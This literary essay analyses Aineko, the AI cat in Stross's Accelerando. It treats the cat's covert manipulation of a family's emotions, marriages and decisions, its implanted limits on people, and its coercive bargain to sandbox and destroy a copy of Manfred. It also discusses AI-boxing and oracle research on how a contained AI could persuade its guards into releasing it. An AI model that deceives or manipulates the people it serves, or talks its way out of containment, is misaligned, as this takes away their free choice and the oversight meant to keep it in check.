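Sirhan does something similar with his grandfather, Manfred. The temple of history in New Japan stores a copy of Manfred, and Sirhan wakes it every four months or so to talk. The copy always starts from the same stored state, with no memory of earlier visits, and sooner or later it always asks what year it is. Sirhan has numbered some of the conversations, and after the tenth repetition he and Rita wrote a standard briefing to save time. He can foresee what a man much cleverer than himself will say because he has had much the same conversation before.

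On the day of the cat's visit, this stops working. Manfred looks disappointed at a point where he has always asked after Amber or made a feeble joke. Then Rita calls in alarm, and Sirhan hurries off, remarking that the cat has turned up. The ghost has refused to come back to life on every previous occasion, but because of this remark it now chooses to do so.

Manfred's departure from the temple may be the best evidence in the book for Aineko's skill. The cat needs an adult Manfred and admits that it can't steal one from the temple. It arrives while Sirhan is kneeling at the shrine, and Sirhan's parting words bring Manfred out voluntarily. Pamela calls it "quite a day for huge coincidences". If Aineko planned it, the cat had to know that Sirhan visits at regular intervals, that he would mention the cat, and that Manfred would be unable to resist. A patient observer could learn all three. Stross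 leaves open whether it was a plan or luck.

### What makes people hard to predict

The first obstacle to the cat's predictions is missing information. A model of Manfred does not automatically fit Manni, although they have the same genes. The cat discovers this when it looks the boy over and remarks that he doesn't much resemble Manfred at his age. It lacks years of records from Manni's implants, which may be why its approach in the square goes so badly. Its knowledge of Sirhan may also be out of date, because he has died, spent about a century in storage, and lived through several long family lives since the refugees left Saturn.

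Sensitivity to small errors also limits prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the errors in a model of someone's mind doubled every minute. Measuring that mind a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only ten minutes, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Brains may well behave like this at the level of single nerve cells, which would make Sirhan's exact words an hour from now impossible to predict. But large decisions are often less sensitive to small errors than the details leading up to them. Sirhan might refuse to hand over his child in any of a hundred different sentences, and a manipulator only needs to predict the refusal.

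A forecast can also fail because the person it concerns hears it. If Aineko told Sirhan that he was about to sit down, and he had decided to do the opposite of whatever it said, he would stay standing. D defeats H in the same way, by doing the opposite of what H predicts. An oracle would not help, because the problem comes from announcing the answer, not from working it out. A predictor can avoid this by keeping quiet, or by announcing only things that people will do even after hearing them. The cat's disguise therefore protects its forecasts as well as its safety, because Manfred could not set out to defy a prediction that he did not know his pet was making. In its speech to Sirhan about being one jump ahead, Aineko never tells him beforehand what he will do next. It waits until he has reacted badly to say that it knew he would.

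Some of what looks like foresight in "Survivor" is control. When the cat insults Pamela to her face, Manfred wonders why she doesn't hit it, and why he feels no urge to attack it either. He concludes that it has implanted limits in both of them. Such limits make them much easier to predict, because they have fewer possible reactions. When Manfred was young, the cat also fed data to his glasses, which gave it some influence over what he reacted to.

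Aineko's reputation for foresight can itself discourage people from speaking. Sirhan abandons a sentence because he assumes the cat already knows how it ends. Later, Manfred raises an objection to the cat's proposal and gets a quick answer. He knows he ought to try another objection, but he stops looking for one because he supposes that Aineko has already prepared a reply to anything he could say.

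## What the cat did to three generations of the family

Before Pamela confronts the cat in "Survivor", she tells Manfred she wants to know how much of their history it scripted and whether the two of them really chose to divorce. The cat replies that it broke up the marriage on purpose, and claims responsibility for much else. Stross scatters the alleged interventions through the chapter, some as confessions by the cat and some as the family's suspicions. The table lists them in the order they happened, along with one that nobody mentions in "Survivor".

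| Alleged act | Who alleges it | What the cat says |
|---|---|---|
| Matched Manfred with Pamela, which led to Amber | The cat | Takes the credit |
| Ended their marriage | Pamela, then the cat | Admits it and gives a reason |
| Steered Amber to Jupiter, away from her father | Nobody, but "Halo" shows it | Called it honest advice at the time |
| Turned Amber's affections from Sadeq to another man | Sirhan | Nothing |
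| Damaged Sirhan's childhood | Sirhan, as a suspicion | Nothing |
| Paired Sirhan with Rita | Pamela, by implication | Nothing |
| Made a bargain with Sirhan | The narrator | Nothing |

### The match and the divorce

The cat's least believable claim is that it arranged the match between Pamela and Manfred, which it describes to Pamela as "a fine piece of work on my part". In "Lobsters", Stross narrates the scene in which Amber is conceived partly from Pamela's point of view, and Pamela has her own reasons. She thinks Manfred gives too much away and decides to take her share first. She ties him up in his hotel room, conceives a child by him without his consent, and tells him to sign the marriage licence after breakfast or hear from her lawyers. If the cat arranged this, it must already have been able to plant a plan in Pamela's mind without leaving any trace in her thoughts, at a time when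 all anyone saw it do was mew and hide under the furniture.

The divorce also has ordinary causes. According to "Troubadour", the couple quarrelled over their frozen embryo. Pamela had joined Parents for Traditional Children, whose members refuse to screen their children for genetic faults that doctors could fix, and Manfred couldn't accept that nature knows best. After repeated rows he left and filed for divorce on grounds of irreconcilable ideological differences.

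Something is also working on Manfred's feelings. For weeks his metacortex has been trying to cure him of wanting Pamela. When he dreams of her, electrodes in his hypothalamus, a brain region involved in drives and emotions, flood him with revulsion and shame. On the train to Paris he senses that "a subtle intrusion" pushed them apart, something that neither of them did. He wonders whether he did it himself, admits that he sometimes feels like a puppet, and tells himself that it is too early for anyone to be hacking people's external minds. A few days later Pamela turns up at Annette's flat in a dress chosen to affect him, and he feels nothing, as if she belonged to another species. Her open hostility also puzzles him, because it isn't like her.

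The cat had the means to interfere, because the metacortex borrowed its processors at night. The cat could have strengthened or redirected a treatment that Manfred already knew about. That would explain why Stross describes the conditioning in "Survivor" as something Manfred did to himself, and later has the cat describe it as something it used on him. The cat could also reach Pamela, whose calls it kept returning after the separation. But the treatment was meant to ease a divorce that was already under way, so it explains why the couple stayed apart much better than why they parted. The cat is also indifferent to Manfred's misery in that chapter, which would be odd if it had caused it.

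The cat says it split up Manfred and Pamela because "a contented Manfred is an idle Manfred", and that doing so got several extra pieces of good work out of him. "Troubadour" only partly supports this. In that chapter, Manfred goes a whole Monday without a patentable idea, can't concentrate, and wonders whether he needs Pamela's domination to invent anything. If he does, removing her was a mistake. The cat could reply that he was happy with Annette at the time, and that his happiness made him idle.

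The divorce does lead Manfred to produce work, mostly because of the money it costs him. To escape the settlement, he sells control of a network of more than a million self-running companies to a firm owned by the Italian Communist Party's pension trust. He first uses the network to hold the rights to a vast collection of twentieth-century music, and releases the recordings to the public. His ally Gianni Vittoria, a former Italian minister, then turns Manfred's attention to legal protection for artificial and uploaded minds. This project would be ideal for an artificial mind that wanted something useful from Manfred, but Stross never shows the cat choosing it.

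### Amber's two lives

In "Halo", the cat talks Amber into leaving Paris and joining the Franklins' expedition to Jupiter. It tells her that Manfred and Annette work all day, go out all night and have no time for a child, and that nobody can serve a writ on her in space. These are decent arguments, and Amber accepts them.

The cat tells Amber that Jupiter is the first stop for anyone who wants to meet the aliens, but it doesn't mention its own interest in the journey or that it has privately copied their second message. This is the best-supported of the cat's interventions. It is also the mildest, because the cat persuades Amber without tampering with her feelings, and she had already asked her father to get her out.

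The accusation that Aineko interfered in Amber's love life is much less well supported. Sirhan "knows" that the cat turned his eigenmother's natural affections away from his real father and towards another man. In the novel, an eigenmother is another version of one's mother, here the uploaded Amber who came back from the router. The real father is Sadeq, and the other man must be Pierre, who is already the uploaded Amber's partner on the voyage out in "Router".

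But Amber and Pierre grow up together on the Franklins' ship, and they are plainly fond of each other before she has spoken to Sadeq. She meets Sadeq as the judge in her mother's lawsuit, and dreads being cast in a cross-cultural version of *The Taming of the Shrew*. If anyone's affections changed, they were more likely those of the Amber who stayed behind and married Sadeq. Sirhan, the child of that marriage, has a personal reason to see it the other way round.

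The two Ambers were the same woman until she uploaded, and then one married Sadeq while the other stayed with Pierre. This is close to a controlled experiment, but it can't show whether the cat influenced her choice of partner, because the cat lived with both women. On the voyage it asks Pierre when he is going to apologise to Amber, and she listens to it too, so it could have influenced both of them in the quarrel. But a single push towards an apology is weak evidence, and the cat itself recruited Sadeq for the crew, which it had no reason to do if it was matchmaking for Pierre.

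### Sirhan's childhood, marriage and debt

Sirhan also wonders, in what Stross calls moments of black introspection, whether the cat caused his failure to relate to his parents. He reasons that it was a pawn in his grandparents' divorce and might still be following instructions buried in it during that fight. Then he considers the opposite, that the pawn was secretly the king and the cat was giving the orders.

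"Survivor" gives a more direct explanation. Sirhan's parents ran him through many alternative childhoods in simulation, speeding through them until they got someone who matched their preconceptions. This scarred him badly, and he promised himself that no child he raised would go through it. His parents treated him much as a breeder would, but the cat would be to blame only if it gave them the idea, and nobody says it did.

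Only Pamela's accusation that the cat arranged "all those odd marriages and divorces" implicates it in Sirhan's marriage to Rita. Stross does write that the cat kept a proprietorial eye on Sirhan, his wife and their child, but that doesn't show it brought the couple together. They have also stayed together through several long lives in New Japan, with long gaps between the cat's visits, so even if it influenced the match, the marriage has needed little help since.

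The narrator states as fact that Sirhan made "a devil's bargain with Aineko" long ago and is terrified that the cat has come to collect. Stross doesn't give the terms in "Survivor", but he mentions the bargain just after recalling that the cat negotiated the first refugee settlements around Hyundai and then vanished into the router network. Sirhan may have promised something in return for safety, but this is only a guess.

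Neither of them mentions the debt when they argue over Manni in the study. The cat may not need to collect it, or may prefer a willing grandfather to a reluctant debtor. Or Sirhan may owe the debt to somebody else, since the cat says that "another copy of me" left through the routers with the other Manfred. In any case, this differs from everything else in the table because Sirhan knew he was agreeing to something, whatever it was.

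### Breeding minds

Pamela thinks these events form a single programme. She tells Manfred that the cat was breeding more than a better Macx, and that it "is trying to breed our minds". Her theory rests on the meme, an idea or habit seen as something that copies itself from mind to mind, as a gene does from body to body. An animal breeder can keep two groups apart until they differ, then cross them and keep the most promising offspring. Pamela believes the cat did this with the family's memes.

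After the divorce, Pamela brought Amber up on school, church and the threat of having her language implants disabled, while Manfred sent her a legal loophole by courier. Amber took after both parents. She thought of founding her own state, a trick worthy of Manfred, after a member of the Franklin group told her to start thinking like her father. As queen, she was as fond of control as her mother. Uploading later split her into two people with separate lives.

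Genes can't be the main point of the programme, because Manni, in the family's fourth generation, is a clone of Manfred, in its first. His body has inherited nothing from Pamela, Amber or Sadeq. Stross jokes that the family tree "is actually a directed cyclic graph", since descent loops from Manfred through Amber and Sirhan to another Manfred.

Manni's mind is less simple. Adult ghosts of him live in the city's simulations, and Stross writes that they grew from a copy of Manni's brain "fertilized" with material from the original Manfred. Pamela uses a very similar word, cross-fertilization, and she also performs the chapter's clearest act of recombination. While lecturing one of these ghosts, she forces a huge store of Manfred's memories on him, and they merge with him although he tries to push them away. The result then drops into the newly revived Manfred, who stumbles in the street as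 he starts to remember being born to Sirhan and Rita. The cat rebuilt this Pamela from memory, so she may be furthering the programme while she denounces it.

She offers little proof that the earlier marriages were part of it. When Manfred doubts her, she asks whether he can think of any other explanation. There are several, since Pamela had her own motives for marrying him and Amber had known Pierre since childhood. Even the decision to raise an ancestor seems to Manfred like a baffling quirk of the local culture.

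The cat's own version is more modest. Asked whether the family is only a pet-breeding programme, it answers "Not entirely", and adds that humans keep pets too. It says that raising new generations of Macxes is a good hobby and that they make interesting pets, but complains that the hobby is limited by their "stubborn refusal to transcend your humanity". A hobbyist can enjoy the animals and interfere only now and then, and the earlier chapters fit that reading much better than the idea that Aineko controlled every match.

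The cat's aim in breeding the family is also unclear. When it talks about Manfred, it wants work out of him, and says that by the time he burned out, "Amber was ready", as though she were his replacement. But when it talks about the whole family, it seems to have wanted them to become something like itself. Its complaint that they didn't fits Sirhan and Rita, who chose a backwater where their son could grow up in the old way, but hardly fits Amber, who has left for the edge of the observable universe without keeping a copy of herself at home.

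### True memories, altered feelings

Manfred asks the cat whether the family's memories are their own. It says yes, and that everything they remember is true in the sense that they really experienced it, though that doesn't mean it "actually happened". Their memories of their experiences are accurate, but the cat manipulated their emotional responses to them.

The meeting in Annette's flat shows how this could work. Manfred remembers the coffee, the lawyers, Pamela's dress and his own indifference to her. If the cat is telling the truth, he remembers all of it correctly and really was indifferent, but the indifference was not his own response to Pamela. The cat's wording also leaves open a worse possibility, that the meeting was simulated. The cat vouches only for what Manfred experienced, and he would remember a simulated meeting just as accurately. The reader has an advantage over Manfred,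 because the earlier chapters narrate the divorce as it happens.

Altering a feeling can do more lasting damage than telling a lie. Someone who suspects a lie can check the facts, but checking won't reveal an altered feeling, because the facts are correct. The feeling also has real consequences. Manfred remembers shrinking from his wife, Pamela, concludes that he no longer loves her, finds someone else, and spends decades as a person who got over her. By the time he learns why he shrank from her, he has built his life on that conclusion.

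Consent becomes hard to judge for the same reason. People usually ask whether someone knew the facts and whether anybody forced them. When Manfred filed for divorce, he knew whom he was leaving and nobody made him go. But if the cat had arranged his revulsion beforehand, his choice would still not have been free, because the cat would have tampered with the feelings he used to weigh the facts.

Nobody chooses where their feelings come from, but Manfred could recognise and object to influences on his other than the cat's. Pamela pumped images of soup kitchens and hospices into his glasses while he was tied up. His metacortex filled his dreams with shame, but he knew about this treatment and wanted the divorce that it served. Annette gave him two unexplained capsules, one of them crystal meth, and that same evening he told her that he loved her. She admitted what was in the capsules when he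 asked. The cat revealed its influence only when it no longer needed him, which left him no chance to object.

Pamela is even worse off. With her arm around Manfred's waist, she finds that she doesn't hate him, though she remembers hating him. The hatred may have been the cat's work and has now worn off, or it may have been her own and the cat left it out when it rebuilt her. She can't tell which, because the judgment she would use to decide also came from the cat.

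### Was there anyone there to do it?

Manfred first objects that Pamela's theory can't be true of the divorce, because "Aineko wasn't even conscious back then!" She asks whether he is sure. The cat takes credit for conditioning Manfred around the time of the divorce, and for splitting the couple up to improve his output. But it then says that the family was not a breeding programme at first, "before I was aware of my own existence".

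These statements contradict each other only if the cat became aware after the divorce, and the cat never says when it did. Pamela thinks that it woke early and hid the fact, perhaps even while she and Manfred believed they were upgrading it. The kittens' minds it absorbed would make this possible. But an early awakening is hard to reconcile with "Troubadour", where the cat is so feeble that two gangsters can apparently shut it down, and where the narrator, who has access to its thoughts, mentions no designs on the marriage.

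Aineko may instead have acted before it was self-aware. Software doesn't need to know that it exists to steer somebody's emotions, and Manfred's metacortex was doing so without, as far as anyone says, having a self. In "Tourist", about five years after the divorce, the cat copies the alien message because of "a deeply hardwired urge to meddle". The same urge could have led it to meddle with the conditioning. When it later says "I", it would be speaking like an adult who describes biting a sibling at the age of two, which they did but didn't plan. This reading reconciles the most evidence, but it means that the cat added the explanation about idle Manfreds afterwards.

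Alternatively, the cat may be lying, and the couple may have separated for the reasons given in "Troubadour". It would have a motive, because the couple could forgive each other more easily if they believed the cat had forced them apart. Manfred trusts the cat to tell the truth only when that serves its interests.

The mismatch may also come from how Stross wrote the book. *Asimov's* published "Troubadour" in 2001, and the novel's closing note dates the end of the writing to April 2004, so Stross may have thought of the schemer of the last chapter after he wrote the toy on the pillow. The phrase "subtle intrusion" in the novel's version of "Troubadour" suggests that he had something like this in mind by the time he assembled the book, though it could just as well describe Manfred's own software.

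### What the family gained

The Macxes owe the cat a great deal. It freed Amber and her companions from their captors beyond the router. After the flight from Saturn, it negotiated the first settlements around Hyundai, without which Sirhan and Rita might have had nowhere to raise a child. It remembered Pamela well enough to bring her back after she died.

Even the divorce may have done Manfred some good, whoever caused it. Pamela had forced the marriage on him. Annette organised his life and, he noticed, made him more comfortable than Pamela ever had. A friend who wanted him to be happy might have advised him to leave, but the cat says it was trying to prevent that sort of contentment.

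The separation harmed Amber. Manfred reached middle age without having met her, and in "Tourist" he can't mention her without pain. Pamela, who had sole charge of her, moved her from school to school, hit her with a telephone, and controlled her so tightly that she sold herself into slavery to get away. If the cat caused the divorce, it helped to create the childhood it later helped her escape. A similar objection applies to the rescue beyond the router, because the cat had encouraged the journey that ended in captivity, and it also needed to escape. Only its help against the Vile Offspring, whom it did not create, seems free of this objection.

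The cat's best defence is its remark that humans keep pets too. Manfred, who championed uploaded lobsters, and Pamela, who rewired the cat's brain as a hobby, have little standing to complain about an owner who rearranges the lives of its animals. But their hypocrisy doesn't justify mistreating them, and Amber, Sirhan and Rita had not rewired anybody. The comparison is also seriously flawed because a person who has a kitten neutered can only guess what it would say about the operation. Aineko boasts that it understands human minds completely, so it must have known what the Macxes would say if it asked them.

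## The cat's last bargain with Manfred

In "Survivor", Aineko for once asks for what it wants. It has received a message from the far edge of the router network, apparently from another copy of Manfred, and can't tell whether the message is a gift or an attack. Aineko wants to shut a copy of Manfred in a sealed computing space with the message until he reaches a verdict, and then destroy him. In return, it will leave the family alone.

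### A letter from himself

The cat explains the message twice, first to Sirhan and then to Manfred. When Sirhan asks what the sender promises, the cat answers, "Everything." After the refugees settled at Hyundai, a second Manfred left through the routers with Amber, another copy of the cat, and partial copies of Sirhan and Rita. According to the message, the travellers have got past the Boötes supercluster, a vast group of galaxies. The sender has found out who built the wormhole network and why, and offers the cat a shortcut to the great minds at the edge of the observable universe.

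This is just what Manfred would write. In "Elector", he argues for such a journey at a party on Saturn. Astronomers have found irregularities in the cosmic background radiation, which he thinks are waste heat from computing on a scale of millions of light-years, and he wants to go and talk to whoever is responsible. He cares less about his own survival than about whether anything will remember that people existed. In the same chapter, Sirhan hopes to persuade the cat to pay for a tour of the alien network, and this may be the origin of the debt he later fears.

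A forger who had got hold of Manfred's mind would write the same thing. The sender could even be a Manfred whom somebody had edited, writing a friendly message in good faith. In "Nightfall", Amber's captors edit her so that she can neither see the cat nor remember it. She wakes up believing that she is thinking for herself, and she shouts "No!" when the cat offers to repair her.

The timing is odd too. Sirhan doesn't expect the explorers back for about 10<sup>19</sup> seconds, or some three hundred billion years, because the wormholes cover only the first part of the route. The message arrives less than two centuries after the family left Saturn. It could have come from where the wormholes end, but then the shortcut it offers would cross the stretch everyone thought was slow. Sirhan also tells his grandfather that nobody should trust the original routers with data, because the dead civilisations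 they served have corrupted them. New Japan strips the routers for their wormholes and sends solid objects through those instead.

### Why it has to be Manfred

The cat tells Sirhan that it wants to be sure the message is not "like the Wunch", the scavengers who came aboard Amber's ship in the bodies of lobsters. In "Router", one of them ate a lawyer who was trying to do business with it, then hatched from its shell looking like Pamela, whose appearance it had evidently taken from his memories. The cat therefore has reason to fear an enemy that looks like someone familiar.

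The message contains a mind, so the cat can't simply read it. Aineko says only a conscious being can authenticate such a messenger. Manfred is the obvious choice because he shares all the sender's memories from before they separated. He can ask about things nobody else knows, and he may notice if the answers come from somebody who isn't quite himself.

Aineko already has an excellent model of Manfred, but that model knows too much about Aineko. If the message is hostile, it could question the model and learn the cat's weaknesses. Cutting out the dangerous memories first wouldn't help, because the gaps would show an attacker what the cat wanted to hide. So the cat needs a Manfred who has never been part of it, and it proposes the following procedure:

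1. Make a running copy of Manfred from the one in the temple of history.
2. Put the copy in a sandbox with the message.
3. Let the two of them interact for what the cat estimates as "a lifetime or two" of the copy's experience.
4. Take one bit of information out of the sandbox, a yes or a no to the question of whether the cat can trust the message.
5. Destroy the sandbox and everything in it.

The cat isn't consistent about which Manfred it needs. It tells Sirhan that the ghost in the temple won't do because it has no continuity, then tells Manfred that it wants a fresh copy from the museum. The living Manfred may no longer be clean enough, because he has just absorbed many memories from Pamela, whom the cat rebuilt. If those memories came from the cat's own store, he carries the contamination it is trying to avoid. In that case it may want him mainly for his permission, since a ghost can't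 be stolen from the temple.

### How much protection one bit gives

A bit is the smallest possible answer, a choice between two alternatives. By accepting only one bit, the cat ensures that the answer cannot contain hidden instructions or a piece of the message itself.

Real researchers have considered the same problem and are less confident of solving it. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that anyone who reads a complex alien message will have to run alien code. A compressed message needs a program to unpack it, and even TeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use, is a full programming language in which somebody could hide a virus. They imagine running an alien artificial intelligence on a computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs beside it. The intelligence offers its keepers a cure for cancer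 and asks for ten per cent more computing power, then one night talks to a guard whose daughter is dying. Hippke and Learned think somebody would eventually let it out.

Aineko's design deals with the guards rather brutally, because the only person who talks to the message never returns. It also resembles one of the two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an AI that only answers questions. They expect most such systems to try to manipulate their users through the answers, and one remedy they propose is limiting how much information an answer can carry.

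The cat's limit still lets a little extra information through. The cat says it will run the copy "to completion", so when the answer arrives also carries information. If the copy could answer on any day of an eighty-year life, the choice of day would carry almost fifteen more bits. An outside reader could prevent this by choosing a date in advance and looking only then.

The bigger weakness is that an attacker needs only one bit. If a hostile message persuades the copy to say yes, the cat will let the whole message in. Hippke and Learned point out that even a small chance of escape in each period becomes a near certainty in the end. If the message had a one per cent chance each year of permanently winning the copy over, it would succeed within eighty years about 55 per cent of the time, and within a hundred and sixty years about 80 per cent of the time. A longer study therefore increases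 this risk, even though it gives the copy more time to detect a lie.

How much the cat learns from a yes depends on how often the copy would also approve a fake. Suppose that half of a hundred such messages are honest, and the copy approves 45 of those 50. If it also approves 15 of the fakes, a yes is right three times out of four. If the fakes are as persuasive as the honest messages and it approves 45 of them too, a yes is right only half the time, and a copy has died without the cat learning anything. The cat could measure how often copies approve fakes by using its own model of Manfred to forge messages and testing them on other copies, but each test would kill another Manfred, and the cat could test only the kinds of forgery it could imagine.

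The copy couldn't settle the matter by proof either. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) considers an "ambassador", an artificial intelligence on a space probe that meets a more intelligent alien one and wants to prove the alien safe. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X. An ambassador that could vouch in this way for its own safety proofs could therefore "prove" any alien safe, including a dangerous one. The theorem rules out only a general guarantee, so someone might still prove a particular program safe, but a mind several steps ahead of Manfred is unlikely to be a program that he can check line by line.

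He might do a little better if the message is what the cat once calls it, "a purported Turing Oracle". The subject suits Manfred, who by the time of "Elector" had spent twenty years as a flock of birds trying to prove the Turing Oracle thesis. He could use the message to predict which of a set of programs would stop. If the prediction was that a program would stop, he could run it and perhaps see it stop. But if the prediction was that it would run for ever, no amount of running could confirm this, so a careful forger would only have to be right about the cases Manfred could check.

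### Why the cat won't spare the copy

Manfred asks whether the cat could rescue the copy afterwards, and the cat refuses for two reasons. If it promised to save the copy after a favourable verdict, the copy would have an incentive to approve a message it knew to be false. A rescued copy would also be a back channel, because the message could have planted an attack in the copy's memories of their lifetime together.

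The cat's point about lying applies only if the rescue depends on the answer. If the cat promised to save the copy whatever it said, the copy would gain nothing by lying. The back channel is a much better reason, since a released copy would carry out a lifetime of memories instead of one bit, but it only justifies never letting the copy *out*. The cat could delete the message, leave the sandbox sealed and let the copy live on inside. It would have to keep a computer running and would never hear from him again. The copy might not be grateful, though. In "Nightfall", Sadeq spends his captivity alone in a luxurious simulated palace, wondering whether he is in hell.

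Destroying the copy no matter what it answers removes its reason to lie but gives it no reason to tell the truth. It also gives the copy a strong reason to stall, because it dies when it answers. A deadline would prevent stalling but wouldn't make the answer honest. A copy that resented its treatment could approve a message it knew to be hostile, hoping the message would destroy the cat.

Manfred's best motive for honesty would be his family. The cat carries detailed models of all of them, and an attacker who took over the cat would get those too. If Manfred thought of this, he would be careful, provided he still cared about people who had left him in a box. Perhaps the cat is relying on its knowledge of him. It doesn't strictly need an honest witness, since one who always lied would be just as useful if the cat knew it.

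### Whether the copy's death counts

Manfred protests that the cat is condemning a version of him to death, which matters to that version even if it doesn't affect him. The cat replies that the victim is a copy, that Manfred and Manni are copies too, and that every atom in Manfred's body changes every few years anyway. It adds that the copy will lose a lifetime or two of unrepeatable experiences that he will never know about, but that this "won't matter to you".

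The remark about atoms weakens the cat's argument. If people survive the replacement of their atoms, what matters about them must be the pattern of their memories and character. After a lifetime in the sandbox, the copy will have a unique pattern, which the cat intends to erase.

The family's habits are harder for Manfred to explain away. Sirhan lets the ghost in the temple lapse after each of their talks, and nobody calls this killing. Children in New Japan murder one another in their games and come back from backups. In both cases somebody very like the dead person carries on and has lost only an afternoon, whereas the sandbox would destroy decades of life. Anyone who thinks death is bad because of what it takes away can therefore accept the temple and the games and still object to the cat's plan.

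The cat has some defense, since the copy would not exist without the experiment and would live at least as long as most people in history. But the copy would spend that life locked up with something that might be trying to destroy its judgment, and it would remember a world where people expect to live for centuries. For everyone else, the experiment might be over very quickly. If the cat ran two eighty-year lifetimes in ten minutes, the copy would live more than eight million times as fast as the people in the room.

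Other characters in the novel have faced the same choice. When Amber's crew need a fake civilisation as a trap for the Wunch, Sadeq refuses to put copies of the crew in it because that would be "an abomination", and he fills it with mindless dummies instead. The lawyer in "Router" takes the cat's view. When one of his copies objected to working for him, he left her in a freezer, reasoning that this isn't murder because he is still there himself. The cat is also doing what Amber's captors did when they woke her without telling her the truth and sent her to deal with Aineko, an intruder they were afraid to approach.

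### What Manfred agrees to

The cat tells the whole family that it will set them free, asks "Understand?" and impatiently orders Manfred to say yes. Pamela urges him to say no just as he says "Yes", which could mean that he accepts the offer or only that he understands it. The cat thanks him for giving it permission "to copy and enslave you", though nobody had mentioned slavery in the terms.

The cat treats Manfred well in one respect, by telling him what the copy is for, that the copy will die, and why the cat won't save it. His yes might be good enough if consent only required information, but it also requires that he could have said no. The cat has implanted limits in him, knows which words will move him, and has left him too discouraged to look for objections. His yes could have been valid if a stranger had made the same offer, but it is worth much less when the cat can work out beforehand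 how to get it.

It is also doubtful whether Manfred can consent for the copy. If the cat copied him as he stood there, the copy would at least remember agreeing, but a copy from the temple would not. The dead there have set conditions for their own return, and Manfred's stored self would wake in a sandbox to learn that a later version of him had traded away his life. People may generally risk their own lives for their families, but it doesn't follow that they may risk a twin's.

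### Pamela as payment

When Manfred asks where Pamela fits in, the cat says, "Oh, she's your payment." The cat has rebuilt Pamela, and the last thing she remembers is stealing a museum piece at Saturn and setting out in it. She threatens to kill the cat if it keeps talking about her as a slave, and it asks what makes her think she isn't one.

The cat's offer to let both of them go is therefore partly a threat. If Manfred refuses, he will presumably leave Pamela in the power of the creature that made her, though the cat never says so. Pamela has no say in the bargain. When Manfred first asks for something in return, she tries to speak, but he shakes his head and she closes her mouth. In the end he accepts over her objection.

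Pamela also helps the cat while fighting it. After merging Manfred's memories into Manni's adult ghost, she proposes to Manfred that they go and question Aineko together. The cat needs that meeting, but it wouldn't have had to program her to arrange it, because an accurate copy of Pamela, furious and curious, would go straight to the cat and take Manfred with her. He would have been suspicious if she had praised the offer. She may be completely sincere, but that doesn't protect him from the cat.

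This leaves Manfred with the same problem as the cat. He is facing a person who claims to be a copy of somebody he knew, and who comes to him through a channel he has every reason to distrust. The cat won't admit such a visitor to its mind until a witness has spent a lifetime with her equivalent, but Manfred puts his arm around Pamela within minutes.

### The killing of the cat

Manni has been standing in the doorway for about a minute. When the cat says "enslave", he screams and leaps at it with the bone scythe that serves as his third arm. The cat claws him badly, but he drags it onto the blade, and it dies before any of the adults can intervene. They briefly hear a triumphant feline laugh through their implants. Rita scolds the boy, who sobs that the cat was going to eat Manfred.

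Pamela asks Manfred whether he believed what the cat said. He replies that he thinks all of it "was intended to make us react exactly the way we did". Manfred, who calls the cat a classical comedian, thinks it wanted to leave their lives and believed a satisfying ending would help, so it gave them good reasons to hate it and provoked Manni into killing its body.

There is good evidence that Aineko provoked Manni's attack deliberately. The cat had disarmed and paralysed Manni earlier that day, so it could have stopped him. Its worst insult comes after Manfred has agreed to the bargain, when provocation could gain it nothing except the attack. The body was only an avatar, and losing it did the cat very little harm. Stross also writes that the cat was ready for Manni, although its flesh fought back by reflex.

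However, Manfred's explanation would fit almost any outcome. If Manni had stayed in the doorway, or if Rita had thrown the cat out, he could have said that the cat had planned that too. Perhaps the cat didn't care what happened to the body and laughed because it had got what it came for. Manfred also doesn't explain why it would want the family to have a satisfying ending. The motive may have been kindness, or it may have been prudence, since people who think they have killed a monster don't go looking for it and are unlikely to ask what became of the copy.

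Just after the killing, Manfred checks a status report from the city's software and sees that his version number has gone up by a point. Stross doesn't explain the change. Somebody may have made a new copy of Manfred, in which case the cat already has what it bargained for. Or something may have altered Manfred himself, and then his new calm, and even his tenderness towards Pamela, would be as suspect as the revulsion the cat says it used on him around the time of the divorce.

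Manfred can't check whether the cat has kept its word. He supposes it has probably killed the copy by now, unless it was lying about that as well. It promised not to come back, but it has at least one other copy of itself, out beyond the routers with the other Manfred, and that copy made no such promise. Stross never reveals whether the answer from the sandbox was yes or no.

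## Who tells the story, and what its author and readers make of the cat

The reader learns about Manfred's bargain only from the narrator of "Survivor", and Stross has said more than once that this narrator is Aineko. If he is right, the cat wrote the scene in which it makes its offer, as well as its own confession and the family's happy ending. The novel never states this outright, and at least two attentive readers learned it only when Stross told them in a comment thread.

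### What Stross has said

In January 2009, the philosopher John Holbo published *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments*, a playful essay about the novel, on the academic blog Crooked Timber. Stross replied in the comments, where he called Aineko "the viewpoint character for the novel" and said that the whole book was arguably the cat's autobiography. On this account, the people at the end are the cat's recollections of its creators, warped by its preferred version of its own origins but now "cut free with a life of their own".

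In a 2013 blog post, "Crib sheet: Accelerando", Stross described the cat as "our narrative perspective" and its body as "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster". In a later comment on the LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, he dropped the qualifier "arguably" and wrote that the narrator is Aineko, that Aineko is not benevolent, and that the human "survivors" of the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons.

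A novel's narrator need not be its viewpoint character. A detective novel, for example, may follow one detective's thoughts throughout while an unnamed voice tells the story. Aineko is hardly the viewpoint character, because Stross spends far more of the book inside the heads of Manfred, Amber and Sirhan. A 2011 review on Fourmilab, a personal website, says that the members of the Macx family provide "our viewpoint", and only then adds, "And then there's the family cat…." It is still worth testing the claim that Aineko is the narrator.

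Stross offered two clues in 2009. One is that the cat changes sex or body in every chapter, and in "Elector" it is an entire city. The other is that, in the finale, its theory of mind proves strong enough to simulate a person completely, memories included. The changes of body show that Aineko isn't really a cat, but they don't indicate who is telling the story. The theory of mind is more helpful, since a narrator who is a character in the story needs some way of knowing what everyone else is thinking, but it shows only that Aineko could have written the book.

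### The voice between the scenes

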